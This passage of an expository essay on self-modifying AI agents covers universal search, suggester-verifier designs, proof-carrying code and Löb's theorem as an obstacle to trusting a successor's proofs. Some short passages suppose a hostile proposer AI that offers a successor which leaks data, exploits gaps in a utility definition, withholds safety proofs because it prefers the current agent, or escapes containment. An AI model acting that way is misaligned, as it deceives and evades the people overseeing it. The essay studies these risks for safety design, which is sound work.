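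Schmidhuber avoids brute force by using *universal search*, a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. The machine tries *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs, instead of trying proofs directly. This helps because a short program can write a long proof. For example, a proof that treats ten thousand cases in the same way fills many pages, but the program that writes it needs little more than a loop.

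In the simplest version, each technique w has a probability P(w) that halves with every additional bit in its program. In phase i of the search, the machine runs every technique whose probability is at least 1/2ⁱ, allows it 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, and undoes its effects before starting the next one. Short techniques therefore get the most time, and every technique's allowance doubles with each phase.

For example, a technique that is 20 bits long and needs 2²⁰ steps (about a million) to write its proof has probability 1/2²⁰, so it first gets enough time in phase 40. The techniques' probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps and the first 40 phases together take fewer than 2⁴¹. A processor that performs a billion steps a second would finish in under two hours, even if undoing each run took as long as the run itself. The resulting proof could be hundreds of thousands of symbols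 long, far too long to find by brute force.

Twenty bits is very short for a program, though. For a technique of 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters, the same calculation gives up to 2¹²¹ steps, which might take the same processor six billion times the age of the universe.

Schmidhuber proves that universal search has an optimal order of complexity. If some technique w can prove theorems of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the search needs at most a constant multiple of f(k), and the constant, 1/P(w), does not depend on k. For the 100-bit technique, it is 2¹⁰⁰. He knows that such constants matter, and criticises earlier methods for hiding slowdowns that typically exceed a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He hopes that a Gödel machine will prove that a faster searcher is worth installing, thereby reducing its constant. It might, but it would have to find the first such proof with the slow searcher. He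 also suggests that the machine store techniques that have worked and spend half its time on programs that build on them, but this too helps only after the first success.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

A cleverer method might find short proofs quickly. Kurt Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann about this in a letter of 20 March 1956, reproduced online as *The Gödel Letter*. He considered a machine that takes a formula and a number n and determines whether the formula has a proof of n symbols. Such a machine exists, because it can try every text of that length. Gödel wanted to know how fast the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine.

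Gödel thought it quite possible that the number of steps would grow in proportion to n or n². Where trial and error takes N steps, he hoped to need only log N or (log N)². In the example with 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ candidates, that would mean about 6,000 or 36 million steps, either of which a laptop could do in a moment. He saw that the consequences would be immense, because mathematicians could leave yes-or-no questions to the machine. They would choose n so large that if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking about the problem any further.

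The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that it can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

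Deciding whether a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols is a problem in NP, because a checker can quickly confirm a proof of that length. It is also *NP-complete*, meaning that a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. For example, a university might have hundreds of exams to schedule and a long list of clashes to avoid. If some timetable avoids every clash, we can prove the sentence "some timetable avoids every clash" fairly briefly by writing the timetable out and checking it against the list. If no such timetable exists, T can refute the sentence by calculation, so T has no proof of it if T is consistent. Anyone who could quickly tell whether a short proof exists could therefore quickly tell whether the timetable exists. The same reasoning works for any other problem in NP.

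*On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss, 1995) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even for propositional logic, which only combines simple statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". It also proves that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to n, which Gödel claimed without proof in the letter. There is still a huge gap between this lower bound and the number of steps that the best known methods take.

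If a machine of the kind Gödel hoped for existed, an agent could find any reasonably short proof with little more effort than it takes to read it, and would gain little from a proposer. As things stand, it may gain a great deal. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so we can't infer from it how hard it is to find a safety proof for a particular, sensibly designed program. People and AI systems regularly find proofs thousands of symbols long without trying 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ texts. They can also fail to find a proof that exists, and then it would be valuable to get one from elsewhere.

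Schmidhuber plays down this limitation, arguing that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much about it either. But his argument covers only the case where no proof exists. If one exists but the machine could not find it within its lifetime, a person or a better prover could supply it.

A Gödel machine could use a proof supplied from outside. Its proof techniques are programs that can read the machine's inputs, so one of them could copy the proof from the input line by line. This program is short compared with most proofs, and its length stays the same however long the supplied proof is. Universal search would find it after a delay that depends on the program's length, and the fixed instructions would stop it from copying an invalid step. A designer who expects proofs from outside can avoid the delay by building the technique in from the start.

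### An agent that only checks

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent of this kind, which they call a *suggester-verifier* architecture. Their suggester is a proposer, a component that may be very intelligent but that the agent does not fully trust, and their verifier is the checker.

Suppose the agent has just made an observation o. It has a definition of expected utility, EU(o, a), which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each action a that it could take after observing o. It also has a fallback policy, which names a default action for every observation. As before, "install this successor" and "keep the present code" both count as actions. The agent then follows these steps:

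1. Look up the fallback action for o, and call it b.
2. Send o to the proposer, and wait for either an error message or an action a with a purported proof p.
3. Write down the target theorem for this action: EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, b).
4. Run the checker for T on the target theorem and p.
5. If the checker accepts, take action a.
6. If it rejects, or if the proposer returned an error, take action b.

The agent never has to calculate EU, only define it precisely enough to state the target theorem. This matters because the definition contains nearly everything the agent assumes about the world, and calculating EU for a given successor might be far beyond the agent's abilities.

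In step 3 the agent writes the target theorem itself. If the proposer wrote it, the agent might receive a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 2 + 2 = 4, or a proof about a different successor.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, provided that the theorems of T are true. If the agent takes action b, it does exactly as well as the fallback. If it takes action a, the checker has accepted a proof in T that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, b), and this inequality holds because T is sound. The argument works for every observation and every proposer, regardless of how the proposer found the proof or why it wanted the agent to have it.

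Suppose that keeping the present code has an expected utility of 0.6. The table shows how the agent responds to four proposals.

| Successor | Its expected utility | Proof supplied | Agent's decision | Expected utility obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | valid | install A | 0.90 |
| B | 0.95 | none | keep present code | 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | invalid | keep present code | 0.60 |
| D | 0.60 | valid | install D | 0.60 |

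The target theorem for C is false and T is sound, so no proposer, however clever, can supply a valid proof for C. The drawback of this protection is that the agent turns down B, the best of the four.

A hostile proposer still has influence because it can offer whichever successor it likes best among those for which it has proofs. Successor D, for example, might send the proposer a copy of the agent's data if the definition of EU attaches no value to privacy. The designers can exclude D by strengthening the target theorem to EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, b) + 0.1. But a proposer could still offer a successor that scores well and also does something the designers forgot to account for in the definition.

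The guarantee is relative to the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as a starting point, since it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. They connect this with AI researcher Ben Goertzel's goal of building systems that are probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. The fallback and the checker guard against destruction, while any benefit depends on the proposer. An agent controlling an aircraft when the proposal arrives would need a better fallback than doing nothing.

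They also point out that a Gödel machine is nearly a special case of their design, with a fallback that turns the agent into another agent of the same type. The choice of fallback strongly affects how hard the target theorem is to prove. If the fallback is to do nothing, the theorem is that installing the program is at least as good as doing nothing, which is a claim about the program and the world. In a Gödel machine, the corresponding claim also covers everything the machine's own searcher might prove later, which raises questions about the machine's own consistency.

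The agent's designers use ordinary mathematics to argue that it does at least as well as its fallback, and they rely on their belief that T is sound. The agent needs neither the argument nor the belief to follow its six steps. A checker gives the same verdict whether or not anyone has considered why its verdicts should be trusted.

### Proof-carrying code

Software engineers had built a system like this almost twenty years earlier, for a more modest purpose. An operating system's kernel, its central program, can access all of the computer's memory. Applications sometimes run faster if they can place a small program of their own inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious one could corrupt any of that memory. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, propose that the kernel publish a safety policy and accept any program that comes with a proof that it obeys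 the policy. They call such a program *proof-carrying code*.

In one of their examples, each entry in a table has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both parts of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel guarantees that register r holds the entry's address when the program starts. Necula and Lee deliberately made the seven-instruction test program a little awkward. It adds 8 to the address to reach the data word, and later subtracts 8 to reach the tag.

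When the kernel receives the program, it works backwards through the instructions and computes a sentence that must hold if the program is to be safe. For this program, the sentence states that whatever r and the memory contain, if the kernel has kept its promise, then:

- the program may read the word at r + 8
- the program may read the word at r + 8 − 8
- if the tag is not zero, the program may write to the word at r + 8

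The proof has to show, among other things, that r + 8 − 8 equals r. Because numbers on a real processor wrap around at 2⁶⁴, the proof must use the fact that r holds a valid register value. The kernel took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof.

The kernel computes the sentence to be proved from the code it received, so tampering cannot get an unsafe program accepted. Altering the program in transit will usually change the sentence, so that the old proof no longer fits, and an altered proof will usually fail the check. If somebody alters either or both and the check still succeeds, the new program also obeys the safety policy.

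Necula and Lee tested the idea on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. They wrote four by hand in assembly language, each between 8 and 47 instructions long. Their prover, which they describe as a toy, took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no help. Checking a proof took the kernel between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. So even for these tiny programs, finding a proof took thousands of times as long as checking it. After the check, the filters ran at full speed with no further supervision, about ten times as fast as the standard filters of the day, which the kernel interpreted step by step. After 1,200 packets, one of the four had saved as much time as its check had taken. That was little more than a second of traffic on the busy Carnegie Mellon University network that supplied the test data.

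These filters had no loops, which made the proofs much easier. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* extends the method to programs with loops by having the producer supply the invariants. In his example, a program adds up the integers in a list, and the invariant is that one register always contains a list of the right type and another always contains an integer. Finding an invariant can take insight, but once the kernel has one, it can mechanically write out what must be proved.

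Necula compares proofs with cryptographic signatures, the more common way of deciding which programs to run. A signature can establish who produced a program, but even reliable people make mistakes, and a few turn out to be malicious. With a proof, the producer's identity doesn't matter. Safety depends only on the kernel's checking procedure and the soundness of its safety policy. The proof checker in the 1996 system was about five pages of C code, short enough that a suspicious user could write a replacement.

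Necula and Lee say the main practical difficulty is generating proofs. When their prover got stuck, a programmer had to step in, usually to add a fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. That example is harmless, but each added fact is an axiom, and a false axiom could allow a proof that an unsafe program is safe. So a producer may suggest an axiom, but the consumer has to decide whether to accept it.

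In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose to apply proof-carrying code to the most powerful AI systems. Advanced AI would discover useful algorithms, write them as ordinary programs and prove that these programs meet human-approved specifications. Computer chips would run only programs that came with such a proof. They expect that the programs would generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They emphasise that people can check the proofs whatever the aims of the system that produced them, because no system can prove a falsehood, however intelligent it is.

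This is right if the formal system is sound and the checker is correct. Otherwise, a more intelligent proposer is more dangerous, because it is better at finding the false axiom or the bug. They also claim that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AI systems will very likely find a vulnerability. But the program q, which searches forever for a proof of its own good behaviour, has neither a safety proof in T nor a vulnerability of the relevant kind. Their claim is more plausible as a rule of thumb for large, complicated software that nobody designed with proof in mind.

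### Whether a proof ever arrives

The idea that the designer of a successor should search for the safety proof came up early in informal discussions of AI safety. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a 2010 forum thread about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), one participant explained that he had been talking about checking proofs, not finding them. He wrote that the AI that designs a successor should find the proof, and that if it cannot, neither people nor the AI itself have any reason to trust the design. That is too strong, because a long record of successful tests is some reason to trust a design. But he had identified the arrangement's main advantage, that the party with the most insight into the design does the difficult work of finding the proof.

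Another participant objected that this assumes an AI willing to do what people ask. While they wait for a program and a proof, it might escape and pursue its own aims. This would not affect the validity of any proof it submits, but the checker cannot control what the proposer does in the meantime. Anyone who uses a powerful AI as a proposer must therefore also contain it and ensure that it can influence the agent only through the files it submits.

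A proposer that stays contained can still withhold proofs. Suppose the agent asks for a safe successor and receives nothing for a year. The successors that the proposer has considered may all be unsafe. One may be safe, but its safety sentence may be independent of T, or its shortest proof may need more memory than exists. A proof of moderate length may exist that the proposer is not good enough to find. Or the proposer may have found a proof and withheld it because it prefers the present agent. The agent can't tell these cases apart, so it keeps to its fallback in all of them. The proposer's honesty doesn't affect whether a submitted proof is valid, but it may well determine whether the agent ever improves.

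The agent can reduce this risk by inviting several proposers to compete, since it needs only one who is able and willing to provide a proof. The checker's result doesn't depend on where a proof comes from, so the agent loses no safety by accepting submissions from strangers or rivals, as long as T is sound and the checker is correct. An agent that relied on expert opinion would instead have to investigate each new expert.

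Proposers also have more freedom than a mathematician with a fixed conjecture, because they can change the successor as well as the proof. If they can't prove one design safe, they can submit a simpler one. They can also insert run-time checks that make the proof easier, much like the wrapper around the Goldbach program. Necula and Lee mention this option but never needed it for their own filters. A successor with millions of lines of code might have no safety proof without such checks.

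A proposer can simplify a successor only so far before it is no longer worth having. Most developers of self-improving systems have not tried to work within that limit. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that even the systems named after the Gödel machine have dropped its requirement for proof. A developer who insists on proof has to accept that the agent may run its present code for a long time, and should choose a fallback that will remain adequate for that long.

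## Löb's theorem and the limits of trusting unseen proofs

An agent waiting for a safety proof might be told that one exists without seeing it. Even if the message is reliable, and so seems a good enough reason to stop waiting, an agent that reasons in T needs the sentence □φ → φ to get from "φ is provable" to φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence only if T already proves φ.

The theorem answered a question that the logician Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had shown that a consistent T cannot prove a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. At first sight, H could be either provable and true or unprovable and false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Martin Löb replied three years later with a much more general result. One half of the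 equivalence is □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H.

### The proof, line by line

Löb's proof relies on three conditions, which hold for all sentences A and B:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can confirm an actual proof of A by calculation.
- (b) T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because one use of modus ponens turns proofs of A → B and A into a proof of B, and T can describe this step.
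- (c) T proves □A → □□A, because T can itself carry out the reasoning behind (a).

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, the substitution trick that produced G gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). In words, L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. T then proves each of these lines:

1. □φ → φ (the assumption)
2. L → (□L → φ) (one half of the equivalence)
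3. □(L → (□L → φ)) (from line 2, by a)
4. □L → □(□L → φ) (from line 3, by b)
5. □L → (□□L → □φ) (from line 4, by b)
6. □L → □□L (by c)
7. □L → □φ (from lines 5 and 6)
8. □L → φ (from lines 7 and 1)
9. L (from line 8, by the other half of the equivalence)
10. □L (from line 9, by a)
11. φ (from lines 8 and 10)

The argument uses the assumption only once, to get line 8. It never uses the meaning of φ, so φ could be false, or could state that a dangerous successor is safe. Suppose a designer adds the whole soundness schema to T as new axioms, with □ now standing for provability in the enlarged system. The enlarged system then proves □φ → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves every φ. Its checker would accept a proof of safety for any successor.

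Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, prove Löb's theorem and both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks. They derive Löb's theorem for any predicate that satisfies the three conditions, then show that the standard provability predicate satisfies them. Work of this kind began in 1986, but Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier version that carries out the incompleteness theorems entirely within arithmetic.

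The three conditions are essential to Löb's theorem. Consider a stricter checker, which accepts p as a proof of φ only if p is valid and no text with a smaller code number proves ¬φ. If T is consistent, this checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the ordinary one. But T can prove that the stricter checker never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. T has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, with some code number m, so the stricter checker could only accept a text numbered m or lower, and T can rule these out one by one. Saitou and Noguchi include a general form of this result, which uses a predicate named after Barkley Rosser. The stricter checker's provability predicate must violate (b) or (c), since Löb's theorem would otherwise apply.

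This loophole is not much help to an agent, because it relies on T being able to refute 0 = 1. If T can neither prove nor refute a safety sentence, there is no general way to infer the sentence from "some proof of it would pass the stricter checker".

### Why T cannot prove its own consistency

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Since T proves 0 ≠ 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which expresses that T is consistent and is written Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

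As shown earlier, a consistent T proves no false safety sentence of the form "for every input and every number of steps, P performs no forbidden action". The argument for this can be formalized in T, so T proves Con(T) → (□S → S) for every such sentence S. The agent therefore needs only one more premise, the consistency of its own system, to conclude that S is true if it is provable.

A stronger system can sometimes provide the premise. Saitou and Noguchi also prove in Lean that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove if it is consistent. But an agent that reasoned in Lean's logic would have the same difficulty proving that logic consistent.

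### One proof at a time

What T can prove about a particular text is quite different. Choose any text p and any sentence φ, and T proves Prf(p, φ) → φ, "if p is a proof of φ, then φ". Nogina (2014), in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*, gives the short argument, which has two cases:

- If p is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and therefore also proves "if p is a proof of φ, then φ".
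- If p is not a proof of φ, a finite calculation shows this, so T proves ¬Prf(p, φ). The conditional then follows because its premise is false.

T therefore proves the conditional separately for each numbered text. It does not follow that T proves the single sentence "for every p, if p is a proof of φ, then φ". Since φ does not mention p, that sentence is equivalent to "if there is a proof of φ, then φ", or □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T proves φ.

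T can run the two-case argument for all p at once, but the conclusion is weaker than we want. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) credits Gödel with first noticing the proof-by-proof fact and cites a stronger version due to the logician Solomon Feferman: T proves that for every p and every φ, T proves Prf(p, φ) → φ. So an agent can know in advance that it will be able to justify accepting any valid proof it receives, but it has to wait for the proof to get the justification.

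The program q, which misbehaves only if it finds a proof in T of its own safety, illustrates this gap. T proves that for every n, there is a proof that q does nothing forbidden in its first n steps. But if T is consistent, it does not prove that q never does anything forbidden. Gadsby gives a general result about properties that a calculation can check for any given number. T proves that every instance of such a property is provable exactly when T proves that its own consistency implies the universal claim. For q, the agent can prove that T's consistency implies q's safety, but by the second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

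Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that logicians have drawn the wrong lesson from that theorem. He takes consistency to mean that no actual derivation ends in a contradiction, and he considers Con(T) a stronger claim. He would express consistency as an infinite list of sentences, one for each text, each stating that its text is not a proof of 0 = 1. He describes a procedure that produces a proof of each sentence in Peano arithmetic, and gives a single proof, also in Peano arithmetic, that the procedure always works. In this sense Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, and Artemov concludes that the result removes "perceived logical barriers" to self-verifying AI.

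A similar formal result has a trivial proof. For any text p, T proves that p is not a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If p is not such a proof, T can show this by calculation. If p is such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that p is not a proof of 0 = 1. The same argument works for an inconsistent system, so it provides no evidence of consistency. Artemov's procedure is less trivial because it relies on partial definitions of truth. Any one derivation contains only formulas up to some level of complexity, and Peano arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to any given level, though not for all formulas at once. As *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) explains, Gödel's theorem rules out a procedure that always draws on the same finite part of Peano arithmetic, but not one that uses more axioms as the derivations become more complex.

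Gadsby takes no position on whether this amounts to a proof of consistency, but the answer makes little difference to the agent. Artemov's procedure works on a given text, and an agent that has the text can check it directly. An agent that knows only that a proof exists somewhere needs the claim about all texts as a single sentence before it can act, and Artemov accepts that Peano arithmetic does not prove this sentence.

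### Being told that a proof exists

In the MIRI interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), the mathematician Nik Weaver imagines that he wants to build a spaceship but must first be sure that it won't blow up. He has an idea for a proof, but the details are tedious, so he writes a program to fill them in and verify the result. The program reports success. If he reasons strictly within one formal system, he then knows that there is a proof that the ship won't blow up, but he doesn't know that it won't blow up until he goes through the proof himself.

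In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver describes the same problem for a machine with an assistant. The assistant reasons in the same system as the machine and sends an alert when it has proved φ. The machine knows that the assistant works correctly, but the alert only lets it infer that φ is provable (□φ). To infer φ itself, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows that every line will pass. This is the problem of *naturalistic trust*, meaning trust in another reasoner in the agent's environment.

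Fetching the proof is inconvenient but solves the problem. It may not be possible in the case Weaver calls *reflective trust*, where the machine itself proves that φ has a proof, but the proof is too long to write out. This can happen with a bounded version of q, a program r that goes through every text with a code number below an enormous N, looking for a proof in T that r is safe. If r finds one, it performs the forbidden action, and otherwise it stops. If T is consistent, r finds no proof, for the same reason as q. Since r eventually stops, T can prove that r is safe by following the entire run, but no such proof has a code number below N. T nevertheless has a short proof that some proof exists, because either the search finds one, or the search fails and the record of the failed run supplies one.

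Saitou and Noguchi construct an arithmetical sentence that works the same way. For the bound, they use a function whose value is 16 at 2 and 2²⁵⁶ at 3, and suggest taking its value at a billion. The sentence is true and provable, but nobody could write out or read a proof of it.

A proposer could give the agent a proof of □φ instead of a proof of φ. Nogina shows that for each particular text u, Peano arithmetic proves "if u is a proof of □φ, then φ". The agent could use this conditional to conclude φ, but proving the conditional may take as long a proof as the proof of φ that the agent was trying to avoid. For r, the proof of the conditional must be that long, because otherwise the agent could combine it with the short proof of □φ to get a shorter proof of r's safety than is possible.

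### Letting "provable" license action

Weaver suggests changing what the agent may do instead of what it can prove. If φ licenses an action, □φ should license it too. The agent still can't infer φ from □φ, so there is no conflict with Löb's theorem. But it can now act on the assistant's alert, and it can install r.

If T is sound, this rule is safe, because when T proves □φ, a proof of φ exists and so φ is true. But consistency, which was enough before, is no longer enough once a designer adopts the rule. Let U be T plus the false axiom that T is inconsistent. U is consistent if T is, because T cannot prove its own consistency. So U proves no false safety sentence of the kind described above. But U also proves that T proves every sentence, and hence that U does too. An agent that reasons in U and follows Weaver's rule could therefore install any successor, though nobody would choose U deliberately.

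The rule extends naturally to □□φ, □□□φ and so on, but the agent has to know how many boxes there are. *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a forum post from 2013, considers a theorem prover that displays a sentence once it has established it in any of these ways. An agent that sees the display knows only that the sentence has some number of boxes in front of it. It can't prove any particular version, so it isn't justified in acting. If the prover also displays the number, the agent can act.

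*Naturalistic trust among AIs* defends the agent's caution with a story about a mathematician who believes a theorem because her thesis advisor told her it was true. The advisor had heard it from her own advisor, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has established that the previous person reasons correctly, but nobody has proved the theorem. To prevent this, provers must display a number, and a prover that relies on another's display must show a higher one, so relying on a display of 1,584 requires displaying at least 1,585. The numbers therefore fall as we trace the chain back, and after finitely many steps we reach somebody with an actual proof.

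Even with the number, Weaver's rule fails in a case he calls *disjunctive trust*. Suppose the agent proves "φ or □φ" but cannot prove either half. In his interview with MIRI, he gives the example of a spaceship that is safe if the Riemann hypothesis is true and provably safe if it is false. The agent is stuck only while it cannot settle the hypothesis. If it proved the hypothesis, for example, it could conclude directly that the ship is safe.

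No further work within T can settle whether the program q is safe. Let S now be the sentence that q is safe. Since q performs the forbidden action only if it finds a proof of S, T proves "S or □S". If T is sound, it proves neither S nor □S. An agent that approved q on the basis of "S or □S" would again be relying on a property of T that T cannot prove. The argument for approval is that either q is safe, or T proves that q is safe, and then q is safe too. But if T did prove S, q would find the proof and perform the forbidden action, so the argument is correct only because a sound T never proves S.

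Suppose the designers build this argument into the system as a rule that infers φ from "φ or □φ", where □ includes proofs that use the new rule. A proposer can then write a version of q that searches for proofs in the new system. The system proves "S or □S" for this program, infers S, and so proves the program safe. The program eventually finds that proof and performs the forbidden action.

The designers could instead leave T alone and accept a proof in T of "φ or □φ" as one more licence. That is safe if T is sound, but the agent will still reject some safe programs. For example, someone can write a program that searches for any licence the agent would accept for installing it, and misbehaves if it finds one. If T is sound, every licensed program is safe, so this program can't have a licence, because a licence would make it misbehave. The program therefore never misbehaves, but the agent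 rejects it.

Weaver also considers ignoring the boxes, so that a sentence licenses whatever it would license with every □ removed. This fails because removing boxes can turn a theorem into a falsehood. For example, T proves □Con(T) → □(0 = 1), which is the second incompleteness theorem expressed in T's own language. Deleting the two visible boxes gives Con(T) → 0 = 1, which is false if T is consistent. Weaver's preferred solution is a new predicate for what an agent is justified in asserting.

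### A proof in the agent's hands

None of these difficulties affects the agent with the ten-million-line file. If the file is a valid proof of φ in T, then T proves φ, and an agent that reasons in T can use φ as it would use a theorem it had found itself. It never has to infer φ from □φ. An agent that only runs a checker and follows a fixed rule doesn't reason about provability at all.

Accepting the proposer's proof requires no assumption about T that the agent doesn't already make, however clever or hostile the proposer is. The agent must rely on T being sound, which it cannot prove, but it does the same whenever it acts on a proof of its own. If that were a reason to reject the proposer's proof, it would be an equally good reason to reject every conclusion the agent has reached in T.

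An agent can lose the benefit of checking a proof if it records only that the proof exists. In the discussion below *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, one commenter describes a program that finds a proof of X, writes "a proof of X exists" to its hard drive, and reads the note after a restart. If the program has only the note, it is in the same position as the machine that receives an alert from its assistant, even though it found the proof itself. Its designers can avoid this by having it record X instead. Once the checker has accepted a proof of X, the program can add X as an axiom and delete the proof file. This doesn't change which sentences it can prove, because X was already a theorem. Adding X because of a message alone would be riskier, because if the message were wrong, X might be unprovable in T, or even false.

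Löb's theorem therefore does not stop an agent from accepting a proof it could never have found itself, but it does limit which proofs anyone can supply. If the target theorem implies □φ → φ for some φ that T doesn't prove, as it may when the successor will itself act on proofs, then T has no proof of the target theorem, so no proposer can produce one.

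## Approving a successor that itself acts on proofs

An agent, or *parent*, must decide whether to install a successor before anyone has written the proofs that the successor will accept and act on. The parent can't check those proofs one at a time, so it has to prove in advance that the successor will act well on whatever it accepts.

Muehlhauser (2013), in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, interviews Fallenstein about a toy AI that takes an action only if it can prove that the outcome will be good. Löb's theorem makes it hard for this AI to approve a new version of itself, even one with the same goals. The new version would act only after proving that the outcome is good, but the AI can't in general infer that a statement is true from the fact that the new version has proved it. Fallenstein calls this the *Löbian obstacle*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello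 Herreshoff described it in a paper the same year.

### From "proved" to "true"

Fallenstein and Soares work through the argument for the design in which an untrusted component makes proposals and a checker decides. Suppose the parent has observed o and is considering an action a that installs a successor of the same design. The parent's fallback action is b, so the theorem to prove is EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, b). Once installed, the successor will make its own observation o′. Let s(o′) be the action it then takes, f(o′) its fallback action, and EU′(o′, x) the expected utility of taking action x after observing o′.

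The parent can prove the target theorem in T from three statements:

1. EU(o, a) is the average of EU′(o′, s(o′)) over the possible observations, weighted by their probabilities, plus a term for the chance that something interferes with the successor and it doesn't act as programmed.
2. If the successor always took its fallback action, this total would be at least EU(o, b).
3. For every o′, EU′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f(o′)).

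For example, suppose EU(o, b) is 0.60. The successor may make one of two observations, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and its fallback actions there are worth 0.7 and 0.6. With probability 0.1, something interferes instead, and the outcome is worth 0.2. If the successor always fell back, the total would be 0.35 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.61, which exceeds 0.60, so statement 2 holds. If statement 3 also holds, the successor's actual choices cannot lower the total, so EU(o, a) is at least 0.61.

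Statements 1 and 2 describe the world, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves them. Statement 3 depends on the successor's reasoning. If we write φ(o′, x) for "EU′(o′, x) ≥ EU′(o′, f(o′))", the argument for it is short:

- For every o′, either □φ(o′, s(o′)) or s(o′) = f(o′). The parent can see this by inspecting the successor's code, which acts on a proposal only if the checker accepts the proof and otherwise falls back.
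- If s(o′) = f(o′), the two sides of statement 3 are equal.
- If □φ(o′, s(o′)), then φ(o′, s(o′)), which is statement 3 for that observation.

T can prove the first two lines, but proving the third requires the soundness schema. The parent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs □φ(o′, x) → φ(o′, x) for every observation and every action. By Löb's theorem, T proves all of these only if it proves every φ(o′, x). T would therefore have to prove that no action is worse than the successor's fallback. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this would make the fallback the worst possible policy, and designers normally choose a fallback because many other actions are worse.

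The designers could use the same argument to justify building the parent because they reasoned about T from outside and could rely on their belief that T is sound. The parent reasons inside T, where that belief is not a theorem. The designers can't fix this by giving the parent a system that asserts its own soundness, because such a system would prove every statement. They could give the parent the soundness schema for a weaker system and have the successor use that system, but then the parent and successor would reason in different systems.

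If the parent requires the successor to act well whatever the successor's own proposer submits, it needs the schema, and even a very capable proposer can't supply a proof of the schema. If the successor's proposer is a particular program, however, there may be another way to prove statement 3 in T, by analysing what that program does. The obstacle blocks a general argument for a whole class of successors, but some successors in that class may still have individual proofs.

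### Two numbers with sum 8 and product 12

The obstacle appears even in simple arithmetic. Suppose a machine has two registers, and its goal is for them to hold two numbers with sum 8 and product 12. Leaving the registers untouched might be worth 0, a correct entry 1 and a wrong entry −100. The parent considers a successor that writes x and y only if it has a proof in T that x + y = 8 and xy = 12.

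The only correct entry is 2 and 6, in either order. If T is consistent, the successor will never write anything else, because T can refute every other pair by calculation. The parent now tries to prove in T that the successor will never write a wrong pair. For the pair 3 and 3, it has to rule out that the successor will ever find a proof that 3 + 3 = 8 and 3 × 3 = 12. T refutes that sentence, so a proof of it would make T inconsistent, and ruling one out amounts to proving Con(T). The parent can't do that in T, even though it can easily prove that 3 and 3 is wrong.

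The example depends on a wrong entry being worse than an untouched register. Otherwise, the parent could approve the successor without trusting its proofs, because nothing the successor wrote could make matters worse. Löb's theorem allows this exception, where the fallback is the worst policy.

### A successor with a faster checker

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a case where the successor differs from its parent only in speed. A machine, A, has limited time to do a task. It uses up to half of that time to check pairs of a program and a purported proof that the program would do the task better than A. If a proof is valid, A turns itself into the corresponding program. If it finds no valid proof, it spends the remaining time on the task using an ordinary method. One of the candidate programs, A′, is a copy of A with a faster proof checker, so it can check more pairs before the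 time runs out.

A′ will examine pairs that A would never have reached. Most people would accept A′ without hesitation, but A has to show that none of these pairs combines a valid proof with a bad program. It can show this for any one pair, since T proves Prf(p, φ) → φ for each particular text p. For a large and varied collection, Christiano argues from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length that A can show the whole collection is harmless only if it can prove directly that the programs in it are improvements. In that case A might as well skip the extra checking and commit to one of those programs.

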